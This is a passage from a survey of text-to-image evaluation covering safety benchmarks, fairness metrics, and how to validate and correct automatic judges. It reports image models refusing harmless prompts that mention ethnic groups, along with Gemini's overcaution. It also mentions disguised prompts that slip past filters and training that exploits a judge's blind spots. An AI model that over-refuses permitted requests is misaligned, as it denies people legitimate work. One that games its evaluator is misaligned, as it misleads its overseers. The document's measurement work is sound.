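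The systems in the table date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Retrying overcame some of the refusals the benchmark recorded, so a protocol also has to specify the number of attempts. Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of the harmful requests in *FVH-Bench*, but in *IMPLICIT-Bench* it returned nothing on all three seeds for a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. Whether it returns an image seems to depend more on the mention of an ethnic group than on the harm the image could do.

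### Disguised prompts need their own score

Some users disguise a harmful request so that the safeguards don't recognise it. A benchmark can test resistance to this, but the result should be kept separate from the ordinary unsafe rate because it depends on how much effort went into the disguise and what the attacker knew about the defence, and it goes out of date as attacks improve. In a combined average, the share of disguised prompts would largely determine the score. Cheng and colleagues leave such prompts out. Zhang and colleagues report them separately, and found that some still got past the four combined filters that had worked so well on plain prompts. Testers who report a separate score should state which collection of disguised prompts they used, how many attempts they allowed, and whether anyone had adapted the prompts to the model under test.

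### Models that also edit images

Many current systems accept pictures as well as text, which creates risks that text prompts alone can't reveal. A harmless photograph combined with a harmless instruction may produce a harmful picture. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,802 test cases for seven tasks. Four of the tasks produce images: generation from text, editing, combining several pictures, and editing over several turns. These four tasks share a set of harmful target pictures, so differences in results between them reflect the type of input and not the subject.

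GPT-5's unsafe rate was 26.4% for generation from text, 29.0% for editing, 31.3% for editing over several turns and 34.8% for combining pictures. On the three tasks with text answers, it was between 5.5% and 12.7%. A benchmark limited to text prompts would therefore have reported only the lowest of the four image rates. Open models often showed the opposite pattern. OmniGen2's unsafe rate fell from 55.8% for generation from text to 17.4% for editing over several turns, though this may only mean that it stopped following the instructions. The team introduced a score based on the model's own assessment of its output to help separate safe behaviour from such failures. A simpler check would be to report how closely the model follows prompts for harmless edits of the same kind.

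*UniSAFE* also averages a risk rating from 0 to 3, in which a refusal scores 0 and a harmless image scores 1. A model therefore gets a better rating for refusing than for finding a harmless way to answer. When combining pictures, GPT-5 has a higher unsafe rate than OmniGen2 (34.8% against 26.1%) but a better average rating (1.27 against 1.43), presumably because it refuses more often. A benchmark meant to discourage over-refusal should give refusals and harmless images the same score.

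*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu et al., 2026) presents Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 malicious requests in six categories, including privacy. Its judge assesses each output twice, once alone and once with a summary of what the user wanted, and the output must pass both times. The first check catches graphic content that came from a legitimate request, and the second can catch an edit that is harmful only because of its purpose. The benchmark reports refusals separately but does not measure over-refusal. Peng and colleagues instead check that the models still do well on general tests such as T2I-CompBench. That wouldn't expose an overcautious filter, because prompts about coloured objects rarely resemble harmful requests.

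### Whose standard of harm?

People disagree about what is unsafe, which is a serious objection to any shared unsafe rate. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety ratings of generated images from a diverse group of raters and found that the ratings differed between demographic groups. Schramowski and colleagues likewise warn that I2P doesn't necessarily reflect the range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the problem with detailed definitions and annotators from several cultures. Definitions make annotators more consistent, but people can apply the same rules, taken here from company policies, and still disagree about what is harmful.

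The usual alternative to a single average is to report each category separately and let readers decide which ones matter to them. This works well when restrictions differ from place to place. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt produce risky images at nearly the same average rate, 79.0% and 77.4%. For explicit sexual prompts, however, the rate is 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20.8% for PixArt, while for bloody content PixArt is worse, at 91.2% against 67.6%. A school and a medical publisher could therefore choose different models from the same table. Safety methods also vary by category. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TRCE lowers the rate for pornography to 3.2% and MACE lowers it to 19.0%, but for illegal activities the rate is 40.1% with TRCE and 15.3% with MACE.

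Category scores don't settle disagreements within a category, such as whether a painted nude counts as sexual content or a particular hand gesture as an insult. Cheng and colleagues can adapt *OVERT* to a local policy by changing the instructions that generate its prompts. In one example, they allow only works by dead authors in the copyright category. But each adapted version is a new suite, so its results can't be compared with the original's. A better approach is to keep the prompts and images fixed and vary the verdict. If a benchmark publishes each image's ratings by region or group of raters, along with the verdict under the shared definition, regulators in Seoul and Berlin can compute different unsafe rates from the same images.

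## Measuring fairness

A safety judge can give a verdict on one picture, but a fairness test usually needs a whole set. Papers also use "fairness" and "bias" for three different quantities:

- Representation is who appears when the prompt names no group, as in "a nurse".
- Rendering is whether the person belongs to the group that the prompt does name, as in "a male nurse".
- Quality parity is whether the pictures are equally good for every group they show and every dialect or language the user writes in.

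If fairness means matching a target distribution, only representation counts as fairness. A results table should still show rendering alongside representation, because attempts to improve representation can make rendering worse.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) reviews papers from 2022 to 2025 and finds no agreed definitions of "bias" and "fairness". It uses "bias" for a measured difference between groups and "fairness" for a difference judged against a stated ideal. The two broad benchmarks that cover fairness use these terms differently from the review.

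| Quantity | HEIM | *T2ISafety* | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Bias | Fairness | Demographic parity (equal shares) or proportional representation (real-world shares) |
| Rendering | No separate score | Not tested | Composition bias, fidelity bias |
| Quality parity | Fairness, multilinguality | Not tested | Performance parity |

A paper that reports better fairness on HEIM has improved something that *T2ISafety* doesn't measure. Under the review's rule, HEIM's fairness aspect is a study of bias because Lee and colleagues don't state an ideal. Even the direction of a result can be unclear. *T2ISafety* describes HunyuanDiT and Kandinsky 2.2 as showing "substantial gender fairness", but they are two of the more skewed models and the intended meaning is substantial unfairness.

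Rendering is fairly easy to score. Testers generate pictures for prompts that name a group, count how many pictures show that group, and list the results for each group separately. Some prompts should go against a stereotype. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which prompts such as "boy feeding woman" tended to produce a woman feeding a boy. A test that checked only for a boy and a woman would count that picture as correct.

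### The distance from a target

To score representation, a tester counts each group's share of the pictures and compares it with the target distribution. The simplest measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |observed share − target share|

The sum runs over all groups. Suppose 90% of the people a model draws for "a nurse" are women. The distance is ½ (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40 from an equal split, and ½ (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03 from a workforce in which 87% of nurses are women. The distance is the share of pictures that would have to show someone from another group for the set to match the target, which is 40 pictures in 100 for the equal split and 3 in 100 for the workforce.

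*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for representation, argues for entropy instead of total variation distance. If the share of men among the nurses falls from 10% to zero, the total variation distance from an equal split rises only from 0.40 to 0.50, the same increase as for any other ten-point fall below 50%. Normalised entropy falls from 0.47 to 0, which reflects the disappearance of a group.

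That is an advantage, but entropy assumes that equal shares are the goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more general form behind the *T2ISafety* score, accepts other targets but becomes infinite if the model draws even one person from a group whose target share is zero. Total variation works with any target and is easier to explain. A benchmark that uses it can address missing groups by also listing those that never appear.

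Testers should calculate the distance from an equal split for each prompt before averaging. If a model draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, the distance is 0.50 for both prompts, but pooling the pictures first would give a distance of zero.

### Equal shares or real ones?

An equal split needs no statistics, so it works for prompts such as "a successful person". It also avoids carrying existing inequalities into new pictures. But it depends on how the tester defines the categories. Chen and colleagues merged seven ethnic groups into five, so East and Southeast Asian people together make up 20% of the target instead of the 29% they would have made up with seven groups.

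The main argument for matching real-world shares is that images with equal numbers of male and female nurses, for example, could mislead viewers about the actual proportions. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is. But the same finding also supports the argument against matching them, since images that reproduce today's imbalance may help to preserve it.

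Real-world targets are also harder to apply, because someone has to choose a country and a year, and most prompts have no matching statistic. Where statistics exist, the generated images often don't match them. In a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi that the review cites, the images came within five percentage points of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations.

Comparing the generated images with the training data also shows how much bias the model itself adds. The review cites a case in which women made up about 10% of the people drawn for "engineer" but 25% of those in the training data, a distance of 0.15 in the direction of the stereotype. But few developers publish the data needed for this calculation.

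Whether an alignment method appears to improve fairness can depend on the target distribution. Suppose the base model draws 80% of nurses as women and the aligned model draws 90%. The distance from an equal split grows from 0.30 to 0.40, but the distance from the share of women in the nursing workforce, 87%, shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03.

A benchmark should publish each model's observed shares along with any distance from a target. Readers can then apply their own target without generating new pictures. The shares also show the direction of a skew, which neither the distance nor the *T2ISafety* score shows. A model that draws 90% women and one that draws 90% men are both 0.40 from an equal split, but they are 0.03 and 0.77 from a workforce that is 87% women.

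Smith and colleagues find that most papers choose a target without defending it. They distinguish "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also states how large a distance is acceptable. They consider target fairness enough for exploring or comparing models but want a threshold, set in advance, before anyone claims a model is fair. This is sensible, but the two are hard to tell apart. The review lists Naik and Nushi's study as an example of target fairness in one section and of threshold fairness in another.

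### Why ten pictures are too few

Chance alone can make a small set of pictures look skewed. A model that draws women and men with equal probability will produce exactly five women in ten single-person pictures only about a quarter of the time. For such a model, the average gap between the observed share of women and one half is 0.12 with 10 pictures and 0.04 with 100. With two equally likely groups, this gap is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of pictures.

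The error from small samples grows with the number of groups. With five equally common groups, a perfectly balanced model has an average total variation distance of about 0.24 with 10 pictures and 0.08 with 100. Entropy has the same error. With two groups and ten pictures, a perfectly balanced model's *T2ISafety* score would average about 0.08 instead of zero.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the error that comes from using few pictures per prompt, because distances are never negative and can't cancel out. A paper with 10 pictures per prompt will tend to report more bias than one with 100, even for the same model. The base and aligned models need the same number of pictures and the same sampling settings, since faster sampling can also change who appears. It would help readers if papers stated the distance a perfectly matching model would get by chance.

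Testing whether a model meets a fairness threshold takes even more pictures. Suppose a model passes if women make up 45% to 55% of the people it draws. A perfectly balanced model would fail about 75% of the time with 10 pictures and 27% of the time with 100. Reducing its failure rate to 5% takes nearly 400 pictures.

### Judging gender and ethnicity by appearance

All these calculations depend on assigning each person to a group, usually with a classifier. The classifier in *HoloFair* got gender right for 97.9% of 518 generated pictures, age for 95.4%, ethnicity for 92.3%, and all three for 89.7%. Its training data included about 20,000 generated pictures, apparently from the same eight models as the test pictures, so accuracy could be lower for a new model. A version trained only on FairFace, a dataset of real photographs, got gender right for 87.2% of the generated pictures.

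Such errors tend to make a skewed model look more balanced. If a classifier mislabels women and men equally often, at a rate e, then

measured share = true share × (1 − e) + (1 − true share) × e

The version trained on photographs has a 12.8% error rate, so it would measure a true share of 90% women as 80%, and the distance from an equal split would fall from 0.40 to 0.30. Testers who know the error rate can calculate the true share from the measured one. In practice, they need a separate error rate for each group, measured on pictures from the model under test.

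The objection in principle is that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender identity or ethnicity. A generated person has neither, so the classifier can only estimate how viewers would perceive the picture. *HoloFair* and *T2ISafety* both use only two gender categories, so their results can't represent anyone else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories oversimplify identity and present their classifiers as tools for auditing groups of pictures, not for labelling individuals.

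Merging categories can also hide the groups that are hardest to label. Chen and colleagues combined Middle Eastern and Latino people under "Others" because annotators agreed least on these groups and the classifier did badly on them. The merged label is more reliable, but a model that never drew a Middle Eastern person could still get a perfect score if it drew enough Latino people. *T2ISafety* has a Latino category and none for Middle Eastern people, so the two benchmarks' scores for ethnicity aren't comparable.

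Several alternatives avoid part of the problem:

- A skin-tone scale records something visible, and Chen and colleagues suggest it for future work. But skin tone is not ethnicity, and lighting changes it.
- A varied panel of people can record how they perceive each person, with "unclear" as a permitted answer. Their disagreement is useful information, but panels are slow and expensive.
- An embedding analysis places pictures in a space of vectors and measures how much they differ, without naming anyone's group. The differences may then come from clothes or backgrounds.

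Perceived labels with known error rates are probably the best main measure for a shared benchmark, along with skin tone and a human check of a sample. Testers should also report how many images they excluded. *HoloFair* filters out hidden or partial faces, which changes the measured shares if some groups appear with covered faces more often.

### HoloFair and loaded words

A model's images can look balanced when the prompt is "a person" but stereotyped when the prompt adds an adjective. *HoloFair* tests this with 300 neutral prompts and 450 that contain one of nine loaded adjectives or a paraphrase of one. The adjectives are aggressive, compassionate, gentle, intelligent, poor, professional, successful, trustworthy and unprofessional, and they come from a psychological theory that people judge others by competence and warmth. Every prompt is for a portrait of one person, and the style, lighting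 and expression vary between prompts.

Chen and colleagues generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of eight models, which gave 6,000 neutral pictures per model and 1,000 for each loaded word. They calculated the normalised entropy for gender, age and ethnicity and took the geometric mean of the three. The hard-case score is the tenth percentile over the nine loaded words, which is in effect a weighted average of the two lowest scores, with 80% of the weight on the second lowest. The combined score is the geometric mean of the neutral and hard-case scores, and higher is better for every score.

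| Model | Neutral prompts | Average over loaded words | Hard cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Show-o | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bagel | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Harmon | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| SDXL | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

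A benchmark with only neutral prompts would have ranked SDXL first, but SDXL has the second-worst score on hard cases. Its gender score is nearly perfect for neutral prompts (0.997) but only 0.24 for "poor", meaning about 96% of the people generated for that prompt were one gender. FLUX.1-dev is never especially balanced, but its mix of people hardly changes with the adjective in the prompt.

The age scores depend more on the choice of target. All eight models score between 0.55 and 0.66 on neutral prompts. A model that drew only two of the three age bands, in equal numbers, would score 0.63, so the models may draw hardly anyone over 60. An equal split across all three bands would require a third of the people to be at least that old, which is a debatable target.

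*HoloFair* and *T2ISafety* have two models in common, SDXL and Show-o. Show-o's gender result corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15 in *T2ISafety* and 59 to 41 in *HoloFair*. In both benchmarks, SDXL is more balanced than Show-o on gender and ethnicity, so the ranking is the same even though the numbers differ. Different prompts and classifiers probably explain most of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also used their classifier to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to be more balanced. Unlike an ordinary reward model, their method, Fair-GRPO, can reward a balanced set. It generates 20 pictures for a prompt and rewards each one according to how rare its group is among them. For gender, the reward is ln((20 − k)/k), where k is the number of pictures showing that gender. If 15 pictures show women, each of those gets about −1.1 and each picture of a man gets about +1.1.

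The combined score rose from 0.52 to 0.68, measured by the same classifier that supplied the reward. CLIPScore hardly changed. Results varied by word. For "aggressive", the less common gender rose from about 0.5% to 9% of the people. For "successful", it fell from 8% to 5.5%, and for "professional" from 27% to 21%, although the paper uses "professional" in its example of near-equal gender representation. The paper doesn't publish the observed shares, so these are calculated from its entropy values, which don't show whether the less common gender was the same before and after training.

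### What happened with Gemini

In February 2024, Google suspended the generation of images of people in its chatbot Gemini, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had shared Gemini's pictures of historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, whose ethnicity didn't fit the period. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

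A common way to increase diversity can cause this kind of failure. Smith and colleagues describe methods that add a random demographic description to prompts that mention a profession but no group. If the software doesn't recognise that a prompt names a group, or that its setting implies one, the added description overrides what the user asked for.

A diversity score averaged over all prompts would reward the mistake. Suppose a model draws five ethnic groups equally often whatever the prompt is. It matches an equal target perfectly, but when a prompt names one of the groups, only 20% of the pictures are right. A benchmark therefore needs three separate scores:

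- For neutral prompts, such as "a nurse", it should report the observed shares and their distance from a target.
- For specified prompts, such as "a male nurse", it should report the share of pictures that show the stated group.
- For historical prompts, such as "German soldiers in 1943", it should report the share of pictures that are plausible for the time and place.

The historical prompts take the most work to prepare because someone has to document which people were present in each setting. Sometimes the range is wide, as it was among soldiers across the Roman Empire. A test that used only settings with one dominant group would reward models that always draw that group.

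Benchmarks should also count refusals for each group, using prompts that differ only in the group they name. Otherwise, a model could avoid errors by not drawing some groups at all. Nano Banana 2's many refusals of prompts about race show that this is a current problem. Smith and colleagues call differences in refusals between groups censorship bias. One of their examples is a system that declined a request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder.

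### Dialects and languages

HEIM's rewritten captions are still a useful test of quality parity. HEIM also tested translated prompts. DALL-E 2, which people rated 4.44 out of 5 for prompt fidelity, lost 0.16 points in Spanish, 0.54 in Chinese and 2.64 in Hindi, while CogView2 did better in Chinese than in English.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) left open models out of its Hindi and Thai tests because the models still handled those languages too poorly. A benchmark should report the score for each language or dialect as well as the gap between them, because a model can close the gap by getting worse in English. Smith and colleagues note that most studies treat any gap above zero as unfair without allowing for measurement error.

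A model that can process prompts in every language may still produce pictures that convey the same cultural values to everyone. Lyu and colleagues tested this with scene descriptions that don't specify a value. For example, a picture of "A teacher and students communicating in a classroom" could show pupils raising their hands while the teacher leads, or a teacher leaning in to listen. Their benchmark, VisionValueBench, covers six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, including individualism and power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy).

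Three vision-language models look for visible evidence of the two opposite orientations, A and B, and a majority decides whether each is present. The score for a dimension is

S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

If 20 pictures show only hierarchy, 60 show only equality and 20 show both, the score for power distance is −0.40. Pictures that show neither don't count.

In a test of six systems on 960 scenes, translating the prompts from English into Chinese changed no cultural dimension by more than 0.09 on average. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States in English prompts had a larger effect, raising power distance by 0.31 and lowering individualism by 0.22. Most systems still leaned towards equality and individualism. When the prompts named no country, the results were generally closer to those for American settings than to those for Chinese ones.

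The small effect of language is more convincing than the exact value profiles. Five people checked the judges' decisions on only 20 pictures and agreed with them 80% to 83% of the time, depending on which evidence the people reviewed. A second scoring method, which listed the possible evidence before seeing any pictures, reversed the overall result for uncertainty avoidance, one of the six dimensions. Systems that had prompt rewriters ran with them on, so the study can't show whether the image model or the rewriter evened out the differences between languages.

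Choosing a target is even harder for values than for gender. Hofstede's scores are national averages, and a Chinese speaker may live in Canada or disagree with the average in China, so it would be wrong to require every Chinese prompt to produce images that show more hierarchy. A shared benchmark could translate its neutral prompts, check that the models can follow the translations, and publish how often different groups of people and values appear for each language, without turning the differences into a fairness score.

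## Choosing and checking the judge

Any judge's errors affect the benchmark's results. For example, a classifier that mistakes some women for men changes a fairness score. Benchmark builders can choose among four kinds of judge.

| Judge | Cost | Repeatability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier or detector | Very low | Near exact, if the version and threshold stay fixed | Misreads pictures unlike those it learned from |
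| Vision-language model | Low for one question, high for dozens | Good for open models, uncertain for closed ones | Miscounts objects, misjudges relations and actions |
| Reward model | Very low | Near exact, if the version stays fixed | Mixes fidelity, beauty and the kind of person shown |
| People | High | New panels give somewhat different answers | Overlook details, disagree on borderline cases |

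Human judges may cost less than benchmark builders expect. For *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark of very hard prompts, Hu and colleagues paid annotators £13.20 an hour. If a verdict takes 20 seconds, 20,000 verdicts would cost just under £1,500, plus the recruitment platform's fees. Automatic judging isn't always cheap, since the vision-language model in *GenOlympiad* processes each picture 59.5 times on average.

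Since owners can change or withdraw closed models, Kamath and colleagues recommend strong open models over GPT-4o, which many recent benchmarks use.

For most benchmarks, the practical choice is to have an automatic judge score every picture and people check a sample. The history of GenEval shows that scores can go far wrong when nobody repeats the human check.

### The GenEval audit

In GenEval's judge, an object detector trained on COCO photographs finds the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and fixed rules compare their positions. When GenEval came out in 2023, its judgements matched human annotators' on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the annotators all agreed. Developers have since reported GenEval scores for many new models, usually two or three points higher than those of earlier models.

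Kamath and colleagues repeated the human check in 2025 with eight models released since 2022. They ran all 553 prompts through every model and, for six of the models, added a second set of pictures made from rewritten prompts. Three people judged each of the 7,742 pictures, giving 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered separate questions about whether the picture matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so that poor drawing would not count against prompt fidelity. The majority decided each verdict, and 85.1% of the verdicts were unanimous.

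The table shows the percentage of correct pictures for the original prompts.

| Model | GenEval's judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

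GenEval's automatic score is within about 3 points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which both came out before the benchmark. For Gemini, it is 17.7 points below the human score, an error several times larger than the gains papers usually report.

The errors also change the ranking. GenEval's judge scores Bagel above Gemini, 78.8 to 75.4, while human raters score Gemini above Bagel, 93.1 to 87.7, a difference of about 30 pictures. A developer relying on the automatic score would have chosen the weaker model. In the human ratings, Gemini leads Qwen-Image by only about four pictures, so the order of those two is less certain.

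Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the generated images. Dining tables in COCO photographs usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. In one of their examples, the detector recognises a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labels a table from the newer model Bagel as a bench, so GenEval marks the table as missing. The position rules cause further errors. A suitcase correctly drawn under a table can fail because their bounding boxes overlap too much.

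This is benchmark drift, in which the judge stays the same while the pictures change, and its scores move away from people's. The drift also hid that the test had become too easy. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025, on pictures for GenEval 2. When asked whether a picture showed the whole prompt, each version agreed well with people on pictures from image models older than itself and less well on pictures from newer ones. Asking about each atom separately reduced the decline, though they warn that it could still appear over a longer period.

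### How well current judges agree with people

Automatic scores were already a poor substitute for human ratings when Lee and colleagues built HEIM in 2023. The correlation between the two was 0.42 for prompt fidelity (CLIPScore), 0.59 for photographic realism (FID) and 0.39 for aesthetics (a predictor from the LAION project). At a correlation of 0.42, CLIPScore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in people's fidelity ratings.

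Newer judges agree better with human ratings. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 800 pictures that people had rated from 1 to 5. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.28 for CLIPScore, 0.46 for TIFA and 0.57 for DSG. VQAScore reached 0.71 with the answering model its developers had fine-tuned for it, and 0.75 with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that needed no special training.

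These figures depend on the pictures and the raters as well as the judge. TIFA originally reported 0.60 for its method, using a different answering model and different ratings. The 800 pictures also come from early image models, such as minDALL-E and Stable Diffusion 2.1. GenEval also had good agreement on old pictures when it was released, so the comparison shows that judges have improved but not that they can handle current models.

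Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model write its own test prompts and rank eight image models using 20 of them. They compared the results with the official rankings of three benchmarks, including GenEval. Their method came closer to GenEval's ranking than older scorers did with 20 randomly chosen prompts. But people disagree with part of GenEval's ranking, so matching it isn't evidence of agreement with people.

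The check in *GenOlympiad* is more informative for current models. Hu and colleagues recruited 41 people to answer 365 of the benchmark's questions about pictures from five image models, with three people answering each question. The verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the benchmark's judge, matched the majority's in 95.3% of cases.

The judge's method matters as much as the choice of model. On 117 hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when asked directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% when it used the benchmark's usual method, drawing boxes or lines that a program then measures. Those marks are checked repeatedly, which is partly why each picture needs so many readings.

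Hu and colleagues also replaced Gemini with GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1. Any two of the three judges agreed on at least 96.7% of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. This suggests that the results depend little on which of the three is used. But judges with similar training can make the same mistakes, such as calling a table a bench, and high agreement would not reveal them.

Another problem is that *GenOlympiad* drops tasks when the judge can't locate the objects, and weak image models lose more tasks this way. Across the tested models, the rank correlation between the share of dropped tasks and the strict score is −0.92. If the dropped pictures tend to be bad, dropping them inflates weak models' scores. The team notes that the judge can also fail on a good picture, for example when one object partly hides another, so only human labels on the dropped pictures could show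 whether the scores are inflated.

A judge's score can also rise without people noticing an improvement. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a method that checks a picture against a list of requirements, then edits or redraws it until it passes or the allotted attempts run out. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, the method raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. In blind comparisons with direct generation and three other methods, people preferred EPIC's pictures for prompt fidelity in 46.7% to 54.1% of cases, depending on the rival, and no difference was statistically significant. With 200 pairs per rival, the study could have missed a small improvement, but the VQAScore gain alone would have made the method look better than the human comparisons did.

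Mun and colleagues also audited the checker inside their method. When it marked a requirement as met, it was right 91.7% of the time. But it detected only 61.8% of the requirements that were met, and only 36.7% of those about actions and who performs them. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the reference answers, so these figures measure agreement between two automatic judges.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

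An agreement rate isn't enough to correct a score. If 2% of a model's pictures are unsafe, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time. Correction requires two separate figures:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe pictures that the judge flags.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of safe pictures that it passes.

If p is the true unsafe rate, the measured rate m is

m = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

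The first term covers the unsafe pictures the judge correctly flags, and the second covers the safe ones it flags by mistake. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95%, and an alignment method lowers the true unsafe rate from 10% to 2%.

Base model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

Aligned model: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

The method has made unsafe pictures five times rarer, but the measured rate has only halved. Nearly three quarters of the pictures flagged for the aligned model are false alarms, and even a perfectly safe model would score 5%. Solving the equation for p recovers the true rate:

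p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the aligned model this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The fairness section's formula for mislabelled women and men is the special case where sensitivity and specificity are equal.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates used in it, and specificity matters most when unsafe rates are low. If testers estimate a specificity of 95% from 200 safe pictures, the true value could plausibly lie between 92% and 98%. The corrected rate for the aligned model could then be anything from zero to 5.3%. With 2,000 safe pictures, that range narrows to about 0.8% to 3.1%.

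#### When the judge's errors differ between models

The formula fails if testers use the same sensitivity and specificity for models on which the judge performs differently. Suppose an alignment method leaves the true unsafe rate at 10%, but the remaining nudity is now stylised or partly hidden, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. The measured rate drops from 13.5% to 9.5%. Correcting it with the old sensitivity gives 5.3%, so the method appears to have nearly halved the unsafe rate, although the true rate has not changed. The risk is greater when developers train a model against the same judge that later scores it, because the training favours unsafe pictures that the judge misses.

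The GenEval audit shows how to tell whether a judge's error rates are fixed or changing. If the detector always accepts 80% of correct pictures (its sensitivity) and rejects 81% of faulty ones (its specificity), the formula gives scores within about a point of the automatic ones for Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Gemini. Much of the growing gap could therefore arise even if the detector were no worse on new pictures than on old ones, because better models produce more correct pictures for it to reject by mistake and fewer faulty ones for it to accept.

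However, fixed error rates can't explain the reversal between Bagel and Gemini. As long as Se + Sp is greater than 1, they make differences between models look smaller but, apart from random variation, don't change the ranking. The detector's error rates must therefore have differed between the two models' pictures, which supports Kamath and colleagues' explanation.

To avoid assuming equal errors, testers can have people label a random sample of each model's pictures and use the difference directly:

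corrected rate = judge's rate on all pictures + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

In the example with stylised nudity, the judge flags 9.5% of all pictures. If the sample is representative, the judge also flags 9.5% of it and people find 10% of it unsafe, so the corrected rate is 10%. The method makes no assumption about the kind of error, but it needs a new sample for every model.

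The sample must include pictures that the judge passed, because labels on flagged pictures alone can't show what it missed. When unsafe pictures are rare, testers can include extra flagged ones and give each less weight in the calculation. Mun and colleagues used this kind of weighting for the 1,000 decisions they audited out of 32,510.

### What reward models also reward

Reward models present a different problem, because there is no true rate of beauty or appeal to correct them against. The standard is people's preferences, which may include preferences about who is in the picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026) examines this in PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP, VQAScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

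The paper's first group of experiments uses the scores to improve pictures. A program repeatedly adjusts the starting noise to raise the score, without changing the prompt or the image model. Some prompts describe a person of a given ethnicity and gender in an everyday scene, such as holding a cellphone. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier labeled sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

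Other prompts name only an occupation, such as doctor. For these, the researchers chose starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, then optimised for a higher score and checked who appeared. Of the pictures that did not initially show a White person, 89.2% did after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures that initially showed a White person nearly always still did afterwards. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

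The second group of experiments scores existing pictures that differ mainly in the ethnicity or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the description was unflattering, such as "dishonest". VQAScore instead ranked pictures of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. This result also matters for controllability, because VQAScore is commonly used to judge prompt fidelity.

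For occupations, the scores partly followed US employment figures, with each gender scoring higher in jobs where it is the majority. But men also scored higher in a substantial number of female-majority occupations, while women had no similar advantage in male-majority ones.

The results on changed pictures come from three models that generate a picture in one step, and other image models or training methods may respond less strongly. The researchers also inferred ethnicity and gender with CLIP, which is one of the scorers under test and the starting point for PickScore and HPS. Some of the apparent changes could be features that CLIP associates with a group but people would not notice. The comparisons of existing pictures avoid that problem because the groups are known in advance, but those pictures also differ in details such as earrings and facial hair.

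Even so, the two sets of results agree in direction for HPS and ImageReward. If an aligned model gets a higher preference score than its base model, part of the gain may therefore come from drawing more White people. Researchers can check this by comparing scores within each group and reporting how often each group appears.

### A routine for validating the judge

A shared benchmark needs a human check that others can repeat whenever the models change.

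1. Collect new pictures for every generation of image models, from both the base model and the aligned one. If the judge is wrong on about a tenth of pictures, 500 random pictures per model will estimate the gap between its score and people's to within about 3 points.
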